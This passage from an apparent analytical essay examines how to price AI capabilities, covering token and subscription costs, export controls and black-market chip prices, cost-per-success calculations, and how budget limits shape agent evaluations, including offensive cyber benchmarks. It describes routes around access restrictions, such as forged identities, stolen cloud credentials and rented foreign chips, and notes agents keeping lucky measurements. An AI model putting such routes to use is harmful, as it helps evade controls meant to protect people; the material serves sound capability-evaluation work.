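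The hourly rate can also depend on how many hours the buyer needs. A buyer may get 100 hours from speakers of a rare dialect for $40 an hour, but may not find enough speakers at any rate to supply 10,000 hours by the end of the month.

### Different prices for the same tokens

Evaluators usually value tokens at list price, as Chen and colleagues did, because list prices are public and others can check the calculation, although many users pay a different price.

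Large customers negotiate discounts in private, and customers who can wait for results can often get discounts too. When OpenAI introduced batch processing in 2024, it charged half price for requests that it could return at any time within 24 hours. This suits jobs with thousands of independent requests, such as correcting transcripts. It is almost useless for an agent that needs each answer before taking its next step, since 100 steps could take 100 days.

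With a flat subscription, the price per token depends on how much the subscriber uses. The 100-step agent run priced earlier costs $6.62 through the API with caching, so a $200 monthly plan is cheaper than the API beyond about 30 such runs a month. A subscriber who fits 300 runs within the plan's limits pays 67 cents per run, while one who makes three pays $67 per run. Anthropic said in July 2025 that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models. At $20,000, the low end of that range, the customer would have paid 1% of the API price.

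Nobody can rely on such a discount for long. Anthropic responded with weekly limits, and a provider can close an account that breaks its rules. But an attack that costs $20,000 at list price might still be possible on a $200 plan.

Free tiers charge nothing up to a limit, after which users have to wait. Somebody who opens a hundred accounts waits less, and the cost of setting up and hiding those accounts becomes the effective price of the tokens. Criminals can also run models at someone else's expense. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who did this with stolen cloud credentials, and calculated that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Anyone who states a capability in dollars should therefore give the list price and say whether the people the claim concerns could plausibly pay much less.

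### Access that is not openly sold

Some models have a price, but most people can't buy access to them. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations working to secure important software. Once their free credits ran out, these organisations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Identity checks make access more expensive for buyers who need to stay anonymous. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. An honest company can comply in a few minutes, but an anonymous buyer has to borrow, buy or forge an identity, and their budget should include that expense.

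Regional limits increasingly depend on who owns the buyer, not just where the buyer is. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from places where it doesn't sell its models, such as China. US chip controls work similarly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), told exporters in guidance dated May 31 to keep seeking licenses for advanced chips meant for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

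Chinese companies had still been able to rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. BIS issued a rule in November to close that route, saying that remote computing should not let anyone get around the limits on shipping chips. It did not mention any price at which access would remain open (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a license since November 19 to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to give companies from those countries more than a set amount of computing power. Data centers that already did so have 90 days to obtain a license.

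The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. A project that needs 4,000 GPU-hours could finish in under three days on 64 chips. But the limit appears to cover all of a data center's customers from those countries together, so other customers could use up the allowance before even a small project starts.

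Sellers can also ration access themselves. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a quota requiring 51% of customers to be non-Chinese. If a provider has already reached its limit, a Chinese company can't get access by offering twice the rent.

An export license can restore a buyer's access to chips without setting a price for that access. Since January 2026, US officials have considered some chip sales to China, including the H200, case by case. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the conditions, which include third-party testing in the United States, identity checks on the customer and safeguards on remote access. A buyer can budget for the lawyers and the tests, but officials may still refuse the license.

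### When a scarcity premium can stand in for a price

Black-market sellers sometimes quote prices for restricted goods, but the trade in servers with Nvidia's B300 chips shows that these quotes are only partly reliable. According to *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese magazine 财经杂志, such a server cost about $550,000 from the factory in the United States. In Shenzhen, the asking price was 5.5 million to 7 million yuan in April and over 17 million yuan by October 10. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the price at up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the US price.

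We can convert the premium into an hourly cost. If a server's eight chips stay in service for four years and run 70% of the time, the $550,000 price comes to $2.80 per chip-hour of use, before power and other costs. At $3 million, it comes to $15.29.

That figure is useful only if buyers can get servers for $3 million. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) described reports of thousands of B300s going up for sale after the November rule. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) gave the $3 million quote but also reported that Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300 servers, so buyers who wanted servers immediately had to choose older chips. The main middleman in the magazine's investigation spent two months looking for B300s and closed no deals. One night he waited outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, but he found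 only 40 or 50 other middlemen.

A black-market quote can be used as a price if people are buying at roughly that price, in the quantity the project needs and before its deadline. The buyer also has to allow for fraud. If sellers charge $3 million per server in advance and a quarter of them deliver nothing, each server that arrives costs $4 million on average, before any legal penalties.

A small project needs some hours on a chip, not a whole server, so rents are better evidence for it than asking prices. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China rose almost 10% from mid-November, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. The 10% only measures change over time, so a small buyer would still need the current rent in China to know how far it exceeds the US rate.

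If the owner won't sell and nobody else can supply the item, it has no price. Entering a huge number in the budget, such as $1 billion for access to a partner-only model, would suggest that a rich enough buyer could get it. Removing every bundle that includes the item and finding the cheapest one left is more accurate. If none is left, the claim should be that this buyer had no known route to the capability on that date, since a partner's employee might already have access and the developer might release the model next month.

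### An illustrative ledger

Suppose an AI agent can't transcribe a rare dialect, but can plan a project, write code and spend money. It builds a speech recognizer, a separate model that turns recordings into text. The figures in this ledger are invented.

| Illustrative item | Quantity | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rented chips | 4,000 GPU-hours | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| API use | Metered tokens | List price | $5,000 |
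| Speech dataset | 1 non-exclusive license | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Hired labor | 200 hours | $60 | $12,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$35,000** |

The $60 hourly rate is an average. Dialect speakers might spend 120 hours transcribing recordings at $40 an hour, a second group might spend 40 hours checking them at $60, and an engineer might spend 40 hours recruiting, managing and fixing problems at $120. Budgeting only for the transcribers would give $4,800 instead of the full $12,000.

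Other buyers would face different totals. Someone whose API requests could all wait for half-price batch processing would save $2,500. If the dataset's owner sold only exclusive licenses, at four to five times the price, the total would rise to between $59,000 and $67,000. If the owner refused to sell, the agent might pay for another 250 hours of labor to make new recordings, for a total of $42,000. If it couldn't find any speakers either, this route would be unavailable at any price.

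The price also depends on how much there is to transcribe. If speakers charge $40 an hour and take six hours to transcribe each hour of speech, hiring them directly is cheaper than building the recognizer when there are fewer than about 146 hours of recordings.

The $35,000 pays for one attempt at building the recognizer. If the recognizer turned out too inaccurate, the agent could reuse the dataset and transcripts, but repeating the chip and API work would cost another $15,000.

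## From cost per attempt to cost per success

The conversions so far give the cost of an attempt, but most attempts at a hard task fail. Suppose that each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and that the buyer stops at the first success. The buyer always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, which puts the buyer back at the start with the same expected cost still ahead. If E is the expected total, then:

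E = c + (1 − p)E, so E = c/p

If each attempt costs $10 and works 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. A buyer with exactly $500 may still get no successes. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per attempt. For the 50 attempts that $500 buys, that chance is about 64%.

| Budget | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|---:|
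| $100 | 10 | 18% |
| $350 | 35 | 51% |
| $500 | 50 | 64% |
| $800 | 80 | 80% |
| $1,490 | 149 | 95% |

A claim that requires 80% reliability should use the $800 figure. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, a 95% chance of at least one success costs about three times the expected cost. Buyers with a $1,490 budget spend about $475 on average, because most of them succeed and stop before using all of it.

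The c in this formula has to average over failed attempts as well as successful ones. Failures often cost more because a stuck model keeps running until its budget runs out, while one that solves the task stops. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the median failed attempt cost more than the median successful one for every agent.

The difference can be large. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on the tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't. Its cost per task, the figure evaluators usually report, was $397, but its total spending came to $838 for each task it solved. The cheapest model, Hunyuan hy4, cost $3.71 per task and $19 per solved task. (These figures use list prices without caching discounts, so actual bills could be much lower.)

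"One attempt" can also mean very different amounts of work. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) point out in *h1* that one theorem-proving system allows 16 revisions of its proof plan per attempt and another allows 50 rounds of work. These systems can be compared by cost per success but not by success rate per attempt, although the cap on each attempt also affects cost per success.

### Paying to check the answers

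Stopping at the first success requires a way to recognize it. If a person has to check every output at $40 each, the expected cost in the example becomes ($10 + $40) ÷ 0.02 = $2,500. Checking accounts for $2,000 of that, so even a free model would save only $500.

Even an imperfect automatic filter can save most of the cost. If it passes every correct output and a tenth of the wrong ones, then for each success the person checks an average of 5.9 outputs instead of 50, and the total falls to $736.

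The same filter accepts 4.9 wrong outputs for every correct one, so without the person, a buyer who uses whatever it accepts will be right only 17% of the time, even after a million attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Experiments with mathematics problems show a similar limit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts per problem and to 98.44% with 10,000. But two common ways to pick the correct answer, taking the most frequent one and using a model trained to score answers, stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts. In Iyengar's analysis of the same data, the most frequent answer was right for only about 43% of problems.

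Formal proof nearly removes the cost of checking in mathematics, because software can check whether a proof written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, is valid. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Lean in *FrontierMath Erdős* to grade AI models on 68 open problems. They contrast this approach with First Proof, where 30 expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, two or three referees per submission, and would have to review a new set of submissions for every new system.

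Most of the money spent on referees goes to rejecting wrong proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which people graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct", or about 15 expert reviews per good solution. The project started from 700 problems, but its success rate can't be taken as 13 in 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that some of the 13 were answers the AI found in existing literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

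Lean also raises c and may lower p, because the model has to write its argument in a form the checker accepts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this can mean rebuilding standard results that Lean's library lacks, sometimes at greater expense than the argument itself. Formal checking is still cheaper than paying a mathematician to read 15 proofs.

### Cost-of-Pass

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Erol and colleagues call c/p the "cost-of-pass". For each problem, the frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among the models and a human expert. They assume the expert is always right, and they average the frontier cost-of-pass over the problems in a benchmark.

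They tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, running each one eight times on up to 128 questions per benchmark. The models are old by now, so the method matters more than the prices. This table gives the best result for a single model when a human expert is available as a fallback:

| Benchmark | Expert's price per question | Best model | Price with model and expert |
|---|---:|---|---:|
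| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | Llama-3.1-8B | $0.00005 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | o3-mini | $0.11 |
| BBQ (social bias) | $0.10 | GPT-4o | $0.006 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | o1 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | DeepSeek-R1 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | o3-mini | $2.03 |

o3-mini apparently never solved a few of the AIME problems, so those went to the $20 expert. Three such problems out of 30 would add $2.00 to the average, which is almost the whole price. The model's own attempts cost about 2 cents each and were right 77% of the time, which alone would suggest a cost per success of around 3 cents.

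Erol and colleagues also tested whether common ways of spending more on each answer were worth the money. Majority voting with three or four votes didn't lower the frontier cost on any benchmark. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, lowered it by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, but not on the other four. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens it needed and stay within that number lowered the frontier cost on all six benchmarks, by between 0.2% and 66.6%.

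A majority vote over three answers triples the cost. Even if wrong answers never agree with each other and a random draw settles ties, the winning answer is correct with probability p + p² − p³, where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. This is at most 1.25 times p, so the cost per correct answer rises by a factor of at least 2.4.

However, this calculation leaves out the cost of checking, as do the main results of Erol and colleagues. When checks are expensive, voting can be worthwhile. If an attempt costs $1, a check costs $40 and p is 50%, the cost per success is $82 without voting. Voting first could reduce that to about $69, because the person would check fewer wrong answers.

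When checking is free, random guessing also looks very cost-effective. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to choose answers at random, and its cost-of-pass on GPQA Diamond was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real entry. Someone who had to pay $40 to check each guess would spend about $160 per correct answer to a four-option question, so hiring the expert for $58 would be cheaper.

Model rankings can also change with the definition of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, but came third on cost per task solved in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. The first ranking is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker may need only one success, and the second is more relevant to a company that wants to automate refunds.

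### What a failed test shows

Suppose an evaluator makes n independent attempts and they all fail. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n. If p were large enough to make that chance less than 5%, the result would be surprising, so the 95% upper bound on p is the value that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 50 failures, the exact bound is 5.8% and the approximation gives 6%.

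If n attempts cost c each and all fail, the evaluator has spent S = nc. Since the success rate p is at most about 3/n, the average cost per success, c/p, is at least about nc/3, or S/3. An evaluator who spends $500 without a success can conclude, with 95% confidence, that a success costs more than about $167 on average, but cannot put an upper limit on that cost.

Supporting the claim "a success costs more than $10,000" takes about $30,000 of failed attempts. Making fewer, more expensive attempts doesn't lower that figure, because the bound depends on the total spent.

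The evaluator also has to value the attempts at the attacker's prices. In the earlier example of a 100-step agent run, caching cut the bill from $44.90 to $6.62. If the evaluator spent $30,000 on such runs without caching, an attacker could buy the same runs for about $4,400, and the test would support a bound of less than $1,500.

*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how little a failed test establishes about a single task. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at 68 problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. A single failure only puts an upper bound of 95% on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. For any one problem, it therefore supports a cost per success above $316, barely more than the $300 attempt.

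Pooling the problems gives a stronger bound, but only on the average cost per success across them. A model that spent the full $20,400 and solved nothing would have a cost per success above about $6,800 on problems drawn from the same mix. Astra's two successes in 68 attempts imply a cost of at most $10,200 each, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly $3,000 to $84,000.

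### When attempts aren't independent

Everything above assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which is often false. On some tasks p is zero, and no number of attempts will help. Iyengar counts 26 of 500 software issues that none of 175 submitted AI systems had fixed, though the next attempt might fix some of these.

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model almost never solves. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. In Iyengar's data, ten attempts solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

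*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) proves that differences in difficulty between tasks make retries more expensive. In one example, half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. At $10 an attempt, trying each task once costs $20 per success. Hard tasks make up 90% of the failures, so retrying each failure once raises the average cost per success to about $25. Solving a given hard task costs $100 on average.

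Huang also measured the effect for OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, OpenHands solved 59.7% of them at an average cost of $0.70 per success. With up to four attempts, it solved 70.0% at an average of $1.32, but each additional task solved on the fourth attempt cost about $10.14, more than 14 times the cost per success on the first.

The right price therefore depends on whether the buyer can choose the task. A criminal willing to break into any of a thousand companies can give up on the difficult ones and pay close to the 70-cent price. One who wants to break into a particular company can't, and may face the $10 price or find that no amount of retrying works.

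Switching to another model helps less than we might hope, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Across Iyengar's mathematics problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Splitting the attempts between them raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points it would have gained if their failures had been independent. AI checkers also make the same mistakes as each other, so paying for a second check often repeats the first one's error. About a third of 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

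Shared causes of failure also weaken the S/3 bound. If a broken tool ruins all 50 attempts, the evaluator has in effect tested the tool once and learned almost nothing about the model.

Dependence between attempts can also make success cheaper. When a model in Moalla and colleagues' h1 system fails to prove a theorem, it keeps its unfinished work and a summary of what went wrong. On five open Erdős problems, continuing from that material could cost less per success than starting again. An attacker who learns from each failure may therefore succeed for less than the bound an evaluator calculated from fresh attempts.

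### The search and the lucky run

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two costs for the same discovery. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in one piece of software, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this lower number makes sense only "with full hindsight".

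The right price is the cost of the whole search, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The $50 figure would suit only a buyer who already knew where to look. At an average of about $20 per run, $50 buys two or three runs. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw that serious, $50 gives about a 0.25% chance of finding one, $20,000 gives about 63%, and $60,000 gives about 95%. These figures are rough because they rest on a single success and the runs examined different parts of the software.

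The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 and all counted as successes, each would cost about $500. That is the price for a buyer who would be satisfied with any of them, but a buyer who needs a flaw as serious as the worst one would pay closer to $20,000. Evaluators should decide which findings count as successes before the search, because otherwise they can choose whichever price they prefer afterwards.

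An automatic tool checked whether the flaws were real, but Anthropic also hired security professionals to validate reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. Their pay would add to the cost of the runs. In 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, the professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating.

Anthropic at least published the cost of the whole search. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a developer announces that its model solved a famous problem for $500, we also need to know how much it spent on failed attempts at that problem and others. If it spent $500 on each of 200 similar problems and solved only one, the solution cost $100,000.

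## How measured capability changes with the budget

Evaluators set the cost of an attempt when they decide how much an agent may spend before they stop it, so the cost isn't a fixed property of the model or the task. A higher limit makes each failure more expensive but turns some failures into successes.

A capability curve shows the success rate at every budget up to the limit. Evaluators can draw one from a single set of long runs by recording how much each run had cost when it first solved its task. If 100 runs each have a $20 limit, and 30 succeed before reaching $5 and another 15 before reaching $20, the curve passes through 30% at $5 and 45% at $20.

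If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do with more money. The 15 late successes in the example would have counted as failures at $5, and some of the 55 remaining failures might have become successes at $40. If the curve has been flat over a wide range of budgets, the score is probably close to the most this model can achieve with those tools and that way of working.

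A curve drawn from long runs doesn't perfectly predict how agents would do in short ones. METR points out that people and agents may work differently if they expect to have a week instead of a day, so an agent that knew it had only $5 might have taken a quicker approach. The curve also counts a run as solved from its first correct submission, even if the agent later changes its answer.

Noise can also make a curve rise when nothing has improved. In a separate experiment, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and plotted the best result so far against total spending. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose because the agents had kept lucky measurements. When METR retested the two models' final programs, they were no faster than the original. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a curve based on token spending alone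 would have left out most of the budget.

### What larger limits revealed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that the institute ran with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in or after November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models, which tended to get stuck sooner.

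The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose, for example, that a model solves 40% of tasks at $5 per attempt and each doubling adds 5 points. Reaching 45% takes $10 per attempt, 50% takes $20 and 60% takes $80.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains the pattern by looking at tasks one at a time. Successful runs on a given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the success rate on that task rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets. This range differs from task to task, so averaging many steep curves gives a gradual one. The average curve is therefore a poor guide for a buyer with one particular task, who may have almost no chance of success after spending $20 but a good chance after spending another $10.

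AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A run that used all 50 million tokens therefore cost less than $1.20 per million, which suggests that most of the tokens were cheap cached input. Irregular's average cost was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, though a few approached $100. A full evaluation needs many runs. At $10 each, five runs on each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost $3,550 per model.

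### The cheapest place to stop

Raising the limit also changes the cost per success. In this invented example of 100 attempts at a set of difficult tasks, each attempt runs until it succeeds or reaches the limit.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total spend | Cost per success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| $5 | 10 | $488 | $49 |
| $10 | 30 | $898 | $30 |
| $20 | 40 | $1,548 | $39 |
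| $40 | 44 | $2,708 | $62 |

A $2 limit stops nearly every attempt before it can succeed. With a $40 limit, the extra time produces few additional successes, and the 56 failures cost $2,240. Cost per success therefore falls and then rises as the limit increases, with its lowest point here at $10. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult challenges. Beyond the lowest point, much of the extra money went to agents that had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem they couldn't solve.

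AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a limit, which makes sense for estimating the price of a typical success on that mix of tasks. But a limit chosen this way can hide what the model is able to do. In the example, 14 of the 44 successes cost more than $10. If a buyer's task always costs at least $15 to solve, no number of $10 attempts will solve it. The earlier rule that S dollars of failures support a cost per success of at least S/3 has the same weakness, because it applies only to attempts with the same limit as the failed ones. An evaluator could spend $30,000 on $10 attempts and learn nothing about the price of success with a $15 limit.

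### The effect on time horizons

AISI followed up with a technical paper in June and a summary in July. In the paper, McFadyen and colleagues brought together results from seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, the newest from April 2026. For five of the benchmarks, they compared the limits that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
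|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but 8.3 points when it didn't. An attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it, whereas someone asking an obscure factual question usually has no such easy way to check the answer.

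The token limit has a large effect on estimated time horizons. AISI had been estimating the length of the security tasks, measured in expert human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years, but acknowledged that this understated the newest models' capability. In the July summary, AISI reported that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14.

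The larger token limit also made progress look faster. For frontier models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller limit. A 60% steeper trend would double them about every 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month and 60% estimates cover different periods.

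Longer tasks are the first to run out of budget. AISI looked for the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, and found that the tokens needed followed a power law:

tokens needed ≈ k × (human time)^a

Here k is a constant and the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0, depending on the set of tasks. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 62% more. AISI also gives rough examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are too loose to use for a budget because they rise much faster than the formula. Under the formula, an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

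Because the power law's exponent is 1 or less, 20 times the tokens should cover tasks at least 20 times as long, but the estimated horizon grew only sevenfold. Models must therefore have failed many of the longer tasks for reasons other than a limited budget. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. Using fewer tokens on tasks that older models could already do contributed less.

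### Where extra money buys less

All six models tested on HealthBench plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. An agent has no test it can run on a medical answer. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and do little when feedback is weak or absent.

When one long run plateaus, money can still improve results if it is spent on separate runs. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten runs, the chance that at least one produced a good HealthBench answer was 78%, compared with 50% for a single long run, though someone would still have to pick out the good answer. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only about 3 points on average and made the three newest models slightly worse, because each attempt needed many tokens to make progress.

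The best way to split a budget can lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down*, a 2026 study of coding agents, rated solutions to a shape-packing puzzle on the Elo scale used in chess. With the same total of 100 million tokens, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the money may therefore underestimate capability at a given budget.

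The evidence from software engineering is more mixed. The gains in the table were small partly because published tests already allow millions of tokens. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens still raised software scores by about 25%. Beyond that, the returns may be poor. After Claude Opus 4.5 hadn't clearly plateaued with 8 million tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, METR (2026) repeated its time horizon test with 32 million. McFadyen and colleagues list this work among the cases of weak or absent gains, and AISI likewise warned in March that METR's results might not show the same growth on all software tasks.

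Larger budgets don't always improve performance, even on security tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token limit made almost no difference to one anonymous model's performance on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. MIRI found that performance eventually plateaued in every release period it examined, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. A limit high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

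### Attack and defense under the same cap

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how agents' performance changes with a budget set directly in dollars. The attack tasks were 39 puzzles from Cybench. In the defense tasks, agents searched the security logs of a fictional company to answer 31 questions about two intrusions. Most agents could spend up to $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the records and counted any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

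| Model | Attack score, $0.80 cap → full budget | Defense score, $0.80 cap → full budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

Extra money helped Opus 4.8 and V4 Flash much more on attack than on defense. Doubling V4 Flash's defense budget again, to $4.20, raised its score by less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues argue that an attacking agent can use the money to explore and recover from false starts, while a defending agent often runs more searches after it has already missed the crucial evidence.

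The pattern rests on those two models, though. GPT-5.5 gained more on defense partly because it had already solved nearly all the attack puzzles for under $0.80. V4 Pro's attack runs had a limit of $0.75, so replaying them at $0.80 couldn't show a gain. The defense questions are also old and public. Without tools, Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%, probably in part because the answers were in their training data, and extra money can't improve a score that a model gets from memory.

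Refusals can also keep a score low at any budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on the attack tasks because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, although other things may have changed between the runs. The first score shows what an unverified user could get by asking directly, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability.

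### How evaluators report costs

Some public leaderboards now show cost next to score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers a series of tests on unfamiliar puzzles, plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. These lines tend to flatten as the model reasons for longer. The leaderboard includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, or about $83 per task on a 120-task test, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve. Some of its costs are estimates based on another model's prices, and such estimates can change, as they did for OpenAI's o3.

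The same model's score and cost per task can vary widely with the software used to run it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. With software from the company Poetiq that has the model repeatedly test and improve its solutions, it scored 54% at $31 per task, about 38 times the cost.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, publishes each model's overall score and average cost per task. But an average at one setting gives only one point on the capability curve and doesn't show whether failed attempts were close to succeeding.

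Among the leading models, a higher price often buys little or no improvement. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala et al., 2026) tested 26 models on turning reports about cyberattacks into rules for detecting them. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 for a total of about $2 across all 50 tasks, compared with 0.72 for $32 for Kimi K3 and 0.69 for $50 for Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.70 in another run, so the order of the scores is uncertain, but the differences in cost are far too large to be noise.

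Garg and colleagues also found that the benchmark's standard limit of 70 messages distorted the results. An agent that reached the limit scored zero, even for stages it had already completed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when the limit was high enough for it to finish.

Token prices are no better a guide, as the earlier comparison of GLM-5 with Opus 5.5 showed. On robot-control tasks in *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest token prices of three Anthropic models but cost $93.30 per success, compared with $11.20 for Claude Fable 5.1. Sonnet succeeded 24% of the time and typically took 301 turns, while Fable succeeded 75% of the time and typically took 73.

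Readers also have to check that the score and the cost cover the same number of runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research tasks. It reports a score of 0.790 and a mean cost of $89.90 per task for Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.772 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5. The scores are each model's best from three runs, but the costs are averages for one run. Three runs would cost about $270 and $50 per task, before any caching discounts.

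Most publications provide too little information for this kind of check. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks they studied, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 93% gave no cost cap and 56% didn't say how many times the model had attempted each task. To use a result in a priced capability claim, a reader needs to know:

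- the limit on each attempt, in tokens or dollars, and whether the agent knew about it;
- the number of attempts, and how the evaluator chose which answer to count;
- the tools, surrounding software and feedback available to the agent;
- the date and source of the prices, and whether they include caching discounts;
- whether the capability curve had flattened by the time the evaluator stopped.

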